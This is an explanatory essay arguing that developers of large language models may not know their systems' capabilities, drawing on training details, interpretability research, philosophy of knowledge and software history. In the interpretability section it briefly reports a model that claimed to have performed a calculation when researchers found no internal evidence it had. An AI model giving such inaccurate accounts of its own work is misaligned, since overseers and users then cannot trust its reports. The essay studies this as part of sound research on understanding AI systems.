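# Why developers may not know how capable their AI systems are

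## The argument, and how a large model is made

The developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may not know how intelligent their systems are, though people often assume they must. That kind of assumption is much safer for most manufactured things. An engineer can work out what load a bridge will bear before it is built, and a programmer who writes a tax calculator can point to the line that applies each rate. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that outsiders are "often surprised and alarmed" to learn that developers do not understand how their own AI works.

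People can know how capable a system is without knowing how it works, just as many drivers know how fast their car goes but could not explain its gearbox. Capability here means what a system can do under suitable conditions, rather than what it did on a given occasion. The argument that developers may not know how capable their systems are starts with how those systems are made.

### What engineers write, and what training writes

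A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons, which are loosely inspired by brain cells. Each connection between two neurons has a strength, called a weight or parameter, and the weights determine what the network does with its input. Engineers write the architecture, which specifies how the layers connect and what arithmetic they perform. They also write a data pipeline that gathers, cleans and mixes the training data, and a training program that runs the data through the network and adjusts the weights. Engineers do not write the weights themselves, so they do not program the features a network learns to detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image network whose early layers learn to detect edges and whose deeper layers combine these to pick out faces.

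The whole process can be seen in *microgpt*, a single 200-line Python file that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2026. It trains a working language model without any outside libraries. In a comment at the top, Karpathy calls it "the complete algorithm" and says everything else is "just efficiency". According to *Karpathy's MicroGPT*, a teaching page about the program, the model learns from 32,000 names and reads 27 symbols (the letters, plus a marker for the edge of a name), and training adjusts its 4,192 weights.

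At each position in a name, the network outputs a probability for every possible next symbol. Training reduces the loss, which measures how wrong these predictions are. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over the data, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the symbol that actually came next. A network that gives 27 symbols equal probability has a loss of ln 27, about 3.3. In one run of 500 steps, which takes a laptop about a minute, the loss fell to about 2.37. Since *e* to the power 2.37 is a little under 11, the network was by then about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 11 symbols, and it could invent plausible names.

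The program lowers the loss by gradient descent. For each weight *w*, it computes the slope ∂L/∂*w*, meaning how fast the loss L would rise if *w* increased slightly, and replaces *w* with *w* − η · ∂L/∂*w*, where η is a small step size. This moves every weight a little in the direction that makes the predictions less wrong. The program then takes the next piece of data and repeats the cycle. Real programs refine this rule, but no one decides at any stage what a particular weight should be. The result also depends on chance, because the weights start out random and the data arrive in a shuffled order. A number called the random seed fixes these chance elements. Karpathy set his to 42; with another seed, the same 200 lines of code would produce a different set of 4,192 weights.

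Leading companies publish little about their training runs, so the best view of a large run comes from an open project. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released their data, code, logs and intermediate versions. The larger model has 32 billion weights, more than seven million times as many as the model of names. Its pretraining, the long first phase in which a network learns to predict the next piece of text, covered 5.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). At 8 million tokens per update, pretraining updated all 32 billion weights roughly two thirds of a million times. The whole process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, including crashes and restarts, and would have cost $2.75 million at market prices.

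A network fresh from pretraining is awkward to use because, as Samuel Bowman (2023) pointed out in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, it tends to continue an instruction as if completing a document, instead of following it. Post-training addresses this by training the network further, using demonstrations of good answers and rewards for outputs that people prefer or that a checker can verify. Ettinger and colleagues made several models that behave differently from the same pretrained network, including one that reasons at length before answering and one that replies directly. They found the settings for this phase largely by trial and error. At one stage they ran four candidate step sizes side by side for 36 hours and compared the results, explaining that the theory of post-training is "less developed".

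The team compared results using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The finished reasoning model scored 96 out of 100 on a set of mathematics problems and 31 on a set of factual questions. The team had every file and log, but it still learned what the model could do by giving it problems to solve.

### Explaining, predicting and changing

Someone who says they understand a system may mean that they can explain how it works, predict what it will do, or change it with a known effect. In ordinary engineering these abilities tend to come together, which is probably why people rarely separate them, but elsewhere a person can have one without the others.

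Eighteenth-century cattle breeders didn't know about genes, but they could predict fairly well that two heavy parents would have heavy calves, and over some generations they could make a whole herd heavier. They could not have correctly explained why this worked.

One line of algebra gives an example of the reverse case. The rule starts with a number *x* between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeats. This rule is all there is to know about how the system works, and a schoolchild can learn it. But the system is chaotic, so a small error in the starting value roughly doubles, on average, at every step. If someone knows the starting value to ten decimal places, the error grows to the size of the whole range after about 33 steps (2 to the power 33 is about 10 billion), and the forecast is worthless after that.

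Some systems can be predicted from a summary, without all the detail. Nobody can track every molecule in a gas, yet temperature and pressure are enough to predict and control it. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubted that brains can be summarized this way, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry the effects of a lifetime. Their doubt seems to apply to trained networks too. The nearest thing a network has to a temperature is its loss, which developers can forecast rather well with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to past runs. But knowing that the little model has a loss of 2.37 is not enough to work out which names it can spell.

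Developers can change a system's behaviour in a predictable way without fully understanding it. Anthropic's researchers found combinations of neurons, which they call features, that correspond to recognisable concepts, and then turned the strength of single features up or down. When they amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. Amodei reported that the company had found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, and guessed that even a small model may hold a billion or more. If so, the researchers could steer a model after identifying perhaps three per cent of its concepts.

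Knowing how capable a system is means being able to predict what it would manage on tasks that nobody has set it yet. The breeder shows that a person can make such predictions without understanding the mechanism, so an admission like Amodei's does not by itself settle whether developers know how capable their systems are. Anyone who holds the weights can compute exactly what the network will output for a given input, but this does not help with prediction, because computing the output means testing the system by running it.

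### The five premises

The argument that developers may not know how capable their systems are goes like this:

1. No contributor to a large AI project understands every component of it.
2. Understanding what the engineers wrote does not reveal what the network learned.
3. Nobody can reliably foresee what a network will learn.
4. So developers must find out what a system can do by testing it.
5. Tests do not fix a system's capability exactly.

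Therefore the developers of a system may not know how capable it is.

The conclusion is only that a developer can know a good deal about a system, for instance that it writes working programs, and still be wrong about its limits. The five premises don't show how large the mistake might be.

Premise 1 is about people. The Olmo 3 paper has more than sixty authors, and AI systems now do part of the work too. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it could lose visibility into its own operations as it relies more on its models for software engineering. It is an open question whether a large team can understand together what no member understands alone, but the argument does not depend on the answer, because premises 2 and 3 would hold even for a lone developer who understood every component. Karpathy is about as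 close to being that developer as anyone could be. He can explain all 200 lines of his code, but none of them is about names, and the same code trained on a list of cities would produce a network that had learned something else.

Larger networks widen the gap that premise 2 describes. Lillicrap and Kording observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that training then fills it with millions of weights. They explained the difficulty in terms of compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules make a player unbeatable. For Go, nobody has found a short set of rules that plays well, despite a long tradition of instructional books. Knowledge of the everyday world looks more like Go. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns hold them, and that they are red in a famous song, but no formula generates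 these facts. A network that has absorbed many such facts probably has no short description either. In 2019 researchers could not readily compress a good image network below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the compressed versions were unreadable to humans. Lillicrap and Kording left open that someone might find a compact language for trained networks, and were sure only that nobody had one yet.

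Premise 3 concerns the time before training. Bowman wrote that a laboratory which pays for a larger model is "buying a mystery box". It can be confident that the model will have valuable new abilities, but it can say little about which ones. His best example is GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020. The model could learn a new task from a handful of examples within one conversation, and OpenAI appears to have discovered this only after training. The model also did much better on hard problems when a user asked it to write out its reasoning, which became known several months after its wide release. Its successor, GPT-4, turned out to have skills that OpenAI did not want, such as teaching laypeople to prepare biological weapons, and OpenAI had to work hard to try to remove them.

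In 2023, Bowman concluded from this that developers inevitably have limited awareness of a model's capabilities when they decide whether to release it, because no known evaluation or analysis could rule out another surprise like GPT-3's reasoning. He worked at New York University and at Anthropic, so he knew firsthand how AI developers work. He made this claim in a part of the paper that he described as more speculative, and he warned that others might not share the views in it.

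The argument has since become close to an official position. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing states that models sometimes develop unexpected capabilities in training, and that these may stay undiscovered until after release and a significant safety incident, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves against lawsuits and include even unlikely risks, so the prospectus is weak evidence of how often this happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is not tied to a share sale, states that how models acquire new capabilities is often difficult to predict, "even for developers", in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*.

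The remaining option is testing, which premise 5 concerns. How much a test shows depends on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training to get a model to show what it can do. Tests can also stop measuring how capable a model is, which happens when the model improves but its score does not. In August 2026 Anthropic reported less confidence than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

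### Whether the black box is exaggerated

Premises 2 and 3 do not quite establish premise 4. A developer who cannot infer a network's abilities from the code, and could not predict them before training, might still discover them by examining the trained network's internals.

In a 2023 post quoted in Axios' *AI's scariest mystery*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote that "the blackboxness of neural networks is vastly exaggerated." In his view, researchers have fantastic tools for reverse engineering networks, and the obstacles are cultural (people think building is cooler than understanding) and political (the money goes to companies and not to research on social effects). Other critics went further and called the talk of mystery a dodge. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a company that can say nobody understands its product has an excuse when the product does harm.

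Axios contrasted Narayanan with, among others, the mathematician Stephen Wolfram, who had described the lore among builders of neural networks that if the setup is roughly right, enough training will usually sort out the details, without anyone needing to understand how the network has configured itself. Their views conflict less than they seem to, because Wolfram was describing an approach that usually works, and Narayanan was objecting to builders' reliance on it.

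Calling a network a "black box" can mean that nobody can look inside it or that nobody has yet understood what is there. James Henry (2026), a self-described armchair researcher, separates these claims well in the blog post *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*. A customer who sends text to a model over the internet and gets text back cannot look inside it. The developer can, because it holds every weight and can inspect any step of the computation, and to that extent Narayanan is right. But an information sheet from Anthropic compares the neurons a developer sees to letters of the alphabet, which mean almost nothing alone and take on meaning in combination, and says that researchers do not know how this alphabet fits together.

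Henry's example of the roundworm *C. elegans* is a good test of the distinction. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists have had the complete wiring diagram since the 1980s, but they still argue about what it does and why. Nobody thinks the worm is a black box in the sense that scientists can't look inside it. Henry finds this reassuring because he sees incomplete understanding as normal in a young field and a reason to build better tools. The example is less reassuring about what developers know, because biologists still disagree after some four decades, and developers want to release a model within months of training it.

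A network is easier to study than the worm in some ways and harder in others. The worm's diagram shows which neurons connect but not how strongly each connection acts in the living animal, whereas a network's weights specify it completely. An experimenter can also switch off any part of a network and rerun it as often as needed. Lillicrap and Kording thought that this made a trained image network far easier to understand than a human brain. But the worm has only 302 neurons, while Olmo 3 has 32 billion weights.

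Researchers have already learned some things by looking inside models. Anthropic's researchers traced how a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin. In another case, a model said it had carried out a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence inside it that it had, as Fortune (2025) reported. Anyone who relied on the model's own account would have been misled. But Amodei wrote that his company had found only a small number of these mechanisms, by hand, and expected millions in a single model, so the findings so far fall far short of an inventory of what a model can do.

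The obstacles Narayanan described have partly gone, as some money and prestige has moved to the work of understanding models. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by September 2026 every leading laboratory had a team working to figure out what its own AI was doing. That same month Evan Hubinger, who leads a group at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's safety methods, wrote that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, perhaps ones that examine a model's internals. In 2025 Amodei had bet that a reliable brain scan for AI would exist within five to ten years. He may be right, and Narayanan may well be right that nothing prevents it in principle, but Premise 4 requires only that nobody can do it yet.

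Other critics accept that developers don't fully understand their systems but deny that this matters much. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often written with Narayanan, warned in VentureBeat of a "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people cannot responsibly use or regulate a system unless they fully understand its insides. He said that most technologies only have to be shown to perform reliably under real conditions. According to Fortune, some experts add that human minds are often opaque too, yet people depend on one another every day.

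These are good replies to the argument that developers don't know what a network can do simply because they don't understand how it works internally. But the replies depend entirely on testing, and methods that work for testing people work less well for models. Someone who passes a hard law exam can nearly always manage the easy parts of the subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the abilities of current AI systems as "jagged", meaning that they excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. Watching a model solve hard problems therefore gives an examiner less information about how it will do on easy ones than watching a person would.

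## Whether a large team can understand what no member understands

Few people claim that anyone on a large AI project understands every component of it. People who dispute premise 1 usually think this doesn't matter, because a company can know more than any one employee does. They argue that if OpenAI or Anthropic understands its systems as a company, the gaps in each employee's knowledge are unimportant.

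Suppose that a bank manager and her deputy each know half of the combination to a safe. Neither can open it alone, but together they can. This is divided knowledge, which a group has even though no member has all of it. Now suppose that the combination also has a middle number, which the locksmith forgot to give to either of them. They can't open the safe even if they pool everything they know. The two cases look alike from the outside, since in both each person knows only part of what is needed. The question for an AI company is whether its staff together know everything they need to understand its systems, or whether some of it is known to nobody.

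### Programs that outlived their authors

The worry is much older than language models. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) describes the programs that the American military used to select targets in Vietnam and to play war games in the Pentagon. Teams of programmers had built such systems over many years by stringing techniques together until they worked, and most of the original programmers had moved on by the time anyone used the systems. So when people began to rely on a system, no person or small group understood its inner workings.

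Weizenbaum, who taught computer science at MIT, concluded that people were making decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly, and that they could no longer change those rules because any substantial modification was likely to break the system. Weizenbaum (1975) explained that when someone patches a program together without a plan, its parts interact more or less by accident, so changing one makes others collapse. His 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* has a chapter on the subject, "Incomprehensible Programs".

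In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium*, Minsky (1967) rejected the belief that computers can do only what their programmers tell them to do. He expected that several programmers would soon work on the same large program, each testing it on their own examples and adding their own fixes. The program would become more effective, and none of them would understand all of it.

But Weizenbaum made exceptions for two big programs, Dendral and Mathlab. Dendral contained more chemistry than many chemists with doctorates know, and Mathlab contained a comparable amount of applied mathematics. Ordinary programming errors aside, a user who thinks Mathlab has given a wrong answer is disputing a mathematical theory that anyone can look up.

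Rosenberg (1980) made this more precise in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised. She argued that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it and for what purpose. An airline's reservation system can be clear to the clerks who use it every day and baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. Her best example of a huge system that people do understand was MACSYMA, a program for solving problems in calculus. Most of its users had no idea what its code looked like, but they knew calculus, so they knew what the program should do and could notice when it went wrong.

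Her example of the opposite kind was the computer system that Bank of America built in the late 1960s. Its designers discovered that no set of rules fully described what the bank's staff did. Routine transactions followed a pattern, but employees handled unusual ones informally, often case by case. This worked, so nobody had needed to write a policy. The designers had to invent rules, which changed how the bank operated.

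Engineers train neural networks mostly for work that is more like the bank than like calculus. Nobody can write down the rules for summarizing a contract or holding a conversation, so the people who build language models usually lack the kind of theory that made MACSYMA comprehensible. They can check a model's arithmetic against the rules of arithmetic, but they have no theory of contracts for predicting which ones it will misread.

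### What programmers carry in their heads

Programmers usually understand the ordinary software they build. In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that this understanding is in the programmers and not in the program. He called it a theory, meaning what a person needs in order to do something well and also to explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of code deals with and why the code is the way it is, and can see how best to change it to meet a new request.

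His main evidence was a story about two groups. Group A wrote a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. Group B wanted a compiler for a slightly extended version of the language on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's work. They received the full annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Group B were capable and highly motivated, but in several major cases they proposed to add a feature with a patch that would have wrecked the design, when the existing structure already had a facility for it that the documentation discussed at length. Members of group A spotted these cases instantly and proposed simple solutions. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without help from group A. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible,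 but that shapeless additions had made it useless.

His other case was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who found faults in it had worked on it full time for several years, since it was being designed. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. Customers' programmers had the documentation and full guidance from the maker, yet they regularly got stuck on problems that the maker's programmers solved easily.

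Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes apparent only when somebody asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. He also held that reviving a program from its documents alone is "strictly impossible". This seems too strong, and Naur himself softened it almost at once, allowing that new programmers might build up a theory at great cost, though probably not the original one. His two anecdotes could hardly establish an impossibility, but they do make it plausible that some of what a team knows is never written down, and that a company can lose it when people leave.

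It is less clear that Naur's cases support premise 1. In his main example, a small team, Group A, apparently did understand its compiler as a whole. He knew that large projects might be different, and criticized a study of one commercial system for ignoring how the design decisions were spread among its 500 programmers, but he did not examine such a project himself. His cases are also about explaining and changing a program, not predicting what it can do. After a compiler's programmers leave, its owners still know that it compiles, because the programmers wrote it to do that. If a laboratory's training team resigned, the laboratory could no longer modify its training code sensibly, but it would still have its test results. It would not have learned much about the model's other abilities from the team even before they left.

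### Taking a colleague's word

Most of what anyone on a large project knows about the rest of it comes from other people. The philosopher John Hardwig thought this was true of nearly all knowledge. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) begins with a list of things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could have looked into any one of them, but not all, and he doubted that he had the ability to look into some. He had struggled with freshman calculus, so he might never be able to follow the evidence for relativity.

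Hardwig thought such beliefs could still be rational. If person A has evidence for a claim, and person B has good reasons to think that A has done the necessary inquiry, then B has good reasons to believe the claim, even if B could not understand A's evidence. Otherwise, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each of them would hold a smaller share of the evidence, and Hardwig found that absurd. He concluded that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself.

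Hardwig's central example was a physics paper about charm particles, which are short-lived subatomic particles. It had 99 authors, and some of them could not have explained how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. No one person had the skills or the time to do the whole experiment. Hardwig saw two ways of describing this. Either each physicist knows the result without having the evidence for it, or the community knows the result and no individual does. He found the second easier to accept.

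Philosophers still disagree about which description is right, but the answer matters little here. On both, the physicists have found something out, and it would be silly to say that nobody knows the result because nobody personally checked all of it. Hardwig's paper is a natural one to cite for premise 1, but it is at least as useful to someone who thinks premise 1 is harmless.

Hardwig pointed out, however, that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence, because trusting the person who makes a claim adds no evidence for it. Each chain in the physics experiment did end that way, since someone had built the detector and someone had measured the tracks.

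The same condition applies to claims about AI systems, such as the claim that a new model cannot plan a complicated fraud. If a manager who believes this asked the engineer who designed the architecture, the engineer would say that the architecture does not settle the question. The people who chose the data could describe it, and the people who ran the cluster could confirm that the hardware had worked. Only colleagues who had tried to get the model to plan a fraud would have evidence about the claim. If they had not tried very hard, the manager's chain would end in weak evidence, even if everyone in it was competent.

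### Why nobody worries about airliners

The strongest reply to premise 1 is that the premise also applies to many things people understand well. No one person could explain every part of an airliner, from the alloys in the turbine blades to the software in the cockpit displays, yet passengers are right to board. The same goes for operating systems such as Windows and Linux.

A company can build an airliner that no employee fully understands because its parts have specifications. A specification describes what a part will do under given conditions. An engine maker, for example, specifies the thrust over a range of altitudes and temperatures. The wing's designers can use that figure without knowing any metallurgy, and someone can check it on a test stand. If every part meets its specification, and the specifications together imply that the aircraft will fly, then the company knows that it will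 fly and would gain little from an employee who understood everything.

A team can understand a system this way only as long as the promises about each part cover how the parts affect one another. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines in a new position, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. It added software to compensate, and the software relied on a single sensor at a time. When a sensor failed, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Somebody understood each of the parts involved: the engines, the software and the sensor. But investigators could work out what had happened because they knew what each part was supposed to do and could compare that with what it did.

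Operating systems support this reply less well than people who use it tend to think. Weizenbaum listed some of them among the systems that had already become too complex for anyone to change safely. When Rosenberg asked computer scientists for examples of incomprehensible systems, large operating systems were a popular choice. Yet their users manage quite well. For example, a programmer whose program saves a file through the operating system needs to know only what the save request does. How well someone understands the system depends on their purpose, as Rosenberg would have predicted.

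Natalie, Weizenbaum's granddaughter, makes this point more general by quoting his 1976 book, where he wrote that understanding something "always means understanding it at a certain level" and that there is no ultimate understanding in practical affairs. An actuary, for example, uses mathematics whose foundations she has probably never studied. If premise 1 required understanding at every level, it would be true of every project and wouldn't distinguish AI from anything else. The important question for AI is whether, at some level, its parts have guarantees that people can check.

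### When the parts do not stay apart

A system is entangled when its parts affect one another, so nobody can change or understand one part separately. The difficulty grows quickly with size, because a system of *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that can interact. Going from ten parts to 100 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950, a factor of 110. Some effects appear only when three parts combine, and the number of possible groups of three rises from 120 to 161,700.

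| Parts | Specifications to check | Pairs | Threesomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |

In most systems, most of these combinations do nothing important. A specification is meant to give engineers good reason to ignore them, so that they can check 100 parts instead of thousands of pairs. In an entangled system, engineers still have to ignore most of the pairs, but they are guessing which ones are safe to ignore.

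Philosophers of science have studied this question most closely in climate models. A global climate model is a large program divided, like an airliner, into separate components. Some represent the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land, and smaller ones represent things like clouds, which are too fine to simulate directly. In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010), Lenhard and Winsberg argued that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to work out how much each component contributes to the model's successes and failures.

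O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, sets out their reasons before disagreeing with them. The components interact continuously while the model runs, rather than each finishing a calculation and handing over the result, so a new cloud component may change the model's behaviour through its effects on the chemistry or the vegetation. Modelers also fix problems with kludges, inelegant patches that make the whole model perform better at the time, for reasons that nobody may fully understand. Later components then come to depend on the kludges. A component that described real clouds poorly might fit the rest of the model better than an accurate one would, because the other components had been developed to work with its mistakes.

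Lenhard (2018), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, later argued that something similar tends to happen in complex simulations generally. In his view, tuning and kludging are to some extent inevitable, and they gradually erode the original separation between components.

As evidence from practice, Lenhard and Winsberg cited projects that compare climate models. The organizers of an early one hoped to trace each model's strengths and weaknesses to its components. A 1998 review conceded that some errors remained unexplained, and a few years later the plans for a successor project barely mentioned this goal.

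O'Loughlin replied that scientists diagnose errors in their models quite often. For example, a model at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research was producing surface temperatures that were too high when it used new emissions data. Scientists ran the model nearly 300 times with different configurations and concluded that the main cause was in the components that produce clouds, because cloud formation depends on the tiny particles in the air that the emissions data described. O'Loughlin also suspected that the comparison projects had been hard simply because they involve dozens of models from different institutions, and no one knows all of those models well.

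I think he is right that "impossible" goes too far, though Lenhard and Winsberg could answer that finding the main cause of an error doesn't show how much of the error it produced. The dispute isn't over. *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022) asks whether scientists can repair, piece by piece, a set of recent models that gave implausible values for how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. But the case from the research centre suggests that entanglement is mainly a matter of effort. With enough runs and a good physical understanding of how clouds should behave, people can untangle a good deal.

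Developers of large AI models are worse off on both counts. If each run cost as much as Olmo 3's, 300 full training runs would cost $825 million and take about 46 years on the same cluster. Developers instead run much smaller experiments and hope the results apply to full-size models. They also have no theory comparable to the physics of clouds from which to work out what a given group of weights should be doing.

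The classic account of entanglement in machine learning is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google. They summed it up as "changing anything changes everything", where "anything" includes the inputs to a learned system, the settings of the training program, the choice of data and nearly everything else an engineer might adjust.

Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms, and every house in the data has exactly one room per 20 square metres. After training, the model might add $2,000 per square metre and $20,000 per room, so it would price a house with 100 square metres and five rooms at $300,000. If an engineer then removes the number of rooms from the data and retrains the model, it must use $3,000 per square metre to get the same prices. The weight on floor area rises by half even though the floor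 area data hasn't changed. Anyone who had read $2,000 as the value of a square metre would have been wrong, because that weight was meaningful only in combination with the weight on rooms.

"Everything" is an exaggeration, because many changes to real systems make no noticeable difference. Google also ran a very profitable business on such systems, so entanglement evidently doesn't stop people from building useful products. But the airliner was manageable because each part could be relied on to do a specified job by itself, and the weight on floor area had no such job. Training a language model adjusts billions of weights together to reduce a single loss, and nothing in the process requires any one weight to have a job that stays the same when the others change.

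### Hundreds of people and one sum

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gives almost no technical detail about how the company built the model, but it lists more than 200 contributors under headings such as pretraining, vision, reinforcement learning, evaluation and deployment. Many of those headings are divided into specific jobs. A reader would not expect the people who kept the hardware running to be able to explain how the company tested the model for dangerous chemistry advice.

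In April 2025 OpenAI released a recorded conversation in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, questioned three of the people who had led the training of GPT-4.5. They said the project had taken hundreds of people and about two years. They also described investigating several problems during the training run that had different symptoms and seemed to have different causes. The team voted on the most likely explanation, and the one that came last was correct. The fault was in a routine for adding up numbers in PyTorch, a free software library that much of the AI industry uses, and it occurred only rarely, depending on the data. When an engineer fixed it, all of the problems went away.

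The team reasonably trusted that routine. Many people use PyTorch, and an error in something as basic as addition should have been found long before. In Hardwig's terms, the team had good reasons to believe that others had good reasons. But nobody, at OpenAI or elsewhere, had evidence about that routine under those particular conditions, so this was a case of the missing middle number.

The story is also a reason not to overstate the importance of entanglement. The symptoms were entangled and misled a very capable team about how many faults there were, but the cause was in one place, and an engineer found it. That was possible because a sum has a specification, so anyone can add the numbers another way and see that the routine has gone wrong. But if a model has learned a slightly bad habit in how it handles medical questions, there is no separate right answer for the weights involved, so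 an engineer can't compare them with what they should have been.

Altman also asked how few people OpenAI would need to train GPT-4 again from scratch. The answer was probably between five and ten. This looks like a good counterexample to premise 1. If a handful of people can now do what once took hundreds, knowledge of these systems can become concentrated quite quickly, and perhaps one day a single person could hold it all.

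The team could be smaller partly because the company had since built better software and used it to train models of similar quality. The five or ten people would therefore be relying on the work of many colleagues, which they could not necessarily reproduce themselves. Still, they would understand a great deal about training, including which data to use and in what proportions, which settings keep it stable, and what usually goes wrong. They could explain the recipe and forecast the loss, and they could probably change the recipe with fairly good results.

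They would be much less able to say what the new model could do. They would expect it to be about as good as GPT-4, and they would probably be right, but only because people had been using and testing GPT-4 for two years, not because they could derive its abilities from the recipe. If the same people had had the recipe in 2022, before anyone had tested the result, they would have known how to make GPT-4 but would have had only a rough idea of what it could do. The lone developer is in the same position, so premise 1 could become false without much damage to the rest of the argument.

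### Code that nobody wrote

Premise 1 is probably becoming more true for now, because AI writes much of the software that companies use to build AI. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune in January 2026 that AI wrote between 70 and 90 per cent of the code across the company. Anthropic was describing the same trend when it later warned investors that it could lose sight of its own operations.

Naur thought that programmers acquire the theory of a program by building it, and that the code is a by-product. If a model writes the code and the engineer only reads and accepts it, the company gets the code without the theory. Naur described programs that die when their team breaks up. A program produced this way might never have been alive, in his sense, although it could work well until somebody needed to change it.

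Weizenbaum had a similar view of programming. In the passage Natalie quotes, he compared it to writing an essay, in which the author writes "because" and then finds nothing to put after it. He thought people write programs largely to find out what they don't understand. Natalie concludes that code from a language model is at best a temporary cover for missing ideas. That doesn't follow from Weizenbaum's point, since an engineer might think through the design and leave only the typing to the model.

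In February 2026, Margaret-Anne Storey, who studies software development at the University of Victoria, called this problem "cognitive debt". Programmers already use the term "technical debt" for the future work they create by taking shortcuts in code. Cognitive debt builds up when a team's software grows faster than the team's understanding of it. Storey described a team of students who had moved quickly for several weeks and then found that they could not make even simple changes without breaking something. They first blamed messy code, but the deeper problem was that none of them could explain why the system was designed as it was or how its parts were meant to work together.

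One story about students does not show how common this is. A randomized trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, which Anthropic published in January 2026, provides some better evidence. They recruited 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, who knew the programming language Python but had not used a particular library for it. All of them did the same short programming tasks with the library, but only a randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant. They then took a quiz, without help, on what they had done. Those with the assistant scored 50 per cent on average, compared with 67 per cent for those who had worked by hand. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The assistant saved about two minutes, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

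How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Some handed over the whole task and learned little. Others asked it for explanations or asked conceptual questions, and they scored about as well as people who had no assistant. But the study did not randomly assign people to these approaches, so perhaps the more curious developers would have scored well regardless.

The trial measured what people remember about an unfamiliar tool after one short session. It did not study engineers who have maintained the same training code for years, and they may well keep their understanding of it while a model does the routine work. Models can also improve engineers' understanding by explaining old code that no one remembers writing, and an engineer can check the explanation against the code. Naur thought people could learn the theory of a program only through contact with its original programmers,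 but he had never seen a tool that could answer questions about 200,000 lines of code at any hour.

Even so, the finding about errors is a little worrying for companies that train large models. Someone at OpenAI had to suspect a sum that most of their colleagues had ruled out, and know the code well enough to check it. If fewer people at a company read code closely, fewer will be able to do this, and the company will depend more on its models to find errors in the code that trains their successors.

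## Why the training data do not settle what a network learns

Even if a company's engineers understood every line of their code and had read all their training data, they wouldn't know what a network would learn from the data. Many different rules usually fit the same data, and those rules can give very different answers in cases the data don't cover.

### Ten labels and 64 rules

Suppose someone wants to tell poisonous mushrooms from safe ones by asking four yes-or-no questions: whether the cap is red, whether it has spots, whether the stem has a ring, and whether the mushroom grows on wood. The answers distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds of mushroom. A rule labels each kind poisonous or safe, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible rules.

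An expert then labels ten of the kinds. Each label eliminates half of the remaining rules, leaving 64, all of which fit the ten labels. Each of the other six kinds is poisonous under 32 of these rules and safe under the other 32. If "red caps are poisonous" fits all ten labels, so does a rule that matches it on those ten kinds and contradicts it on the other six. Both rules fit the labels equally well, so if a learner ends up with one of them, something other than the data must have determined which one.

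More labels help, but real problems are much bigger. Thirty yes-or-no questions have over a billion possible combinations of answers, and a million labels would leave more than 99.9 per cent of those combinations without a label.

Engineers usually hold back some of their data and test the finished network on it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could produce many different networks that do equally well on held-back data. The test eliminates some rules, but the held-back data come from the same source as the rest, so if nobody ever picked a red mushroom with a ring, the test won't include one either.

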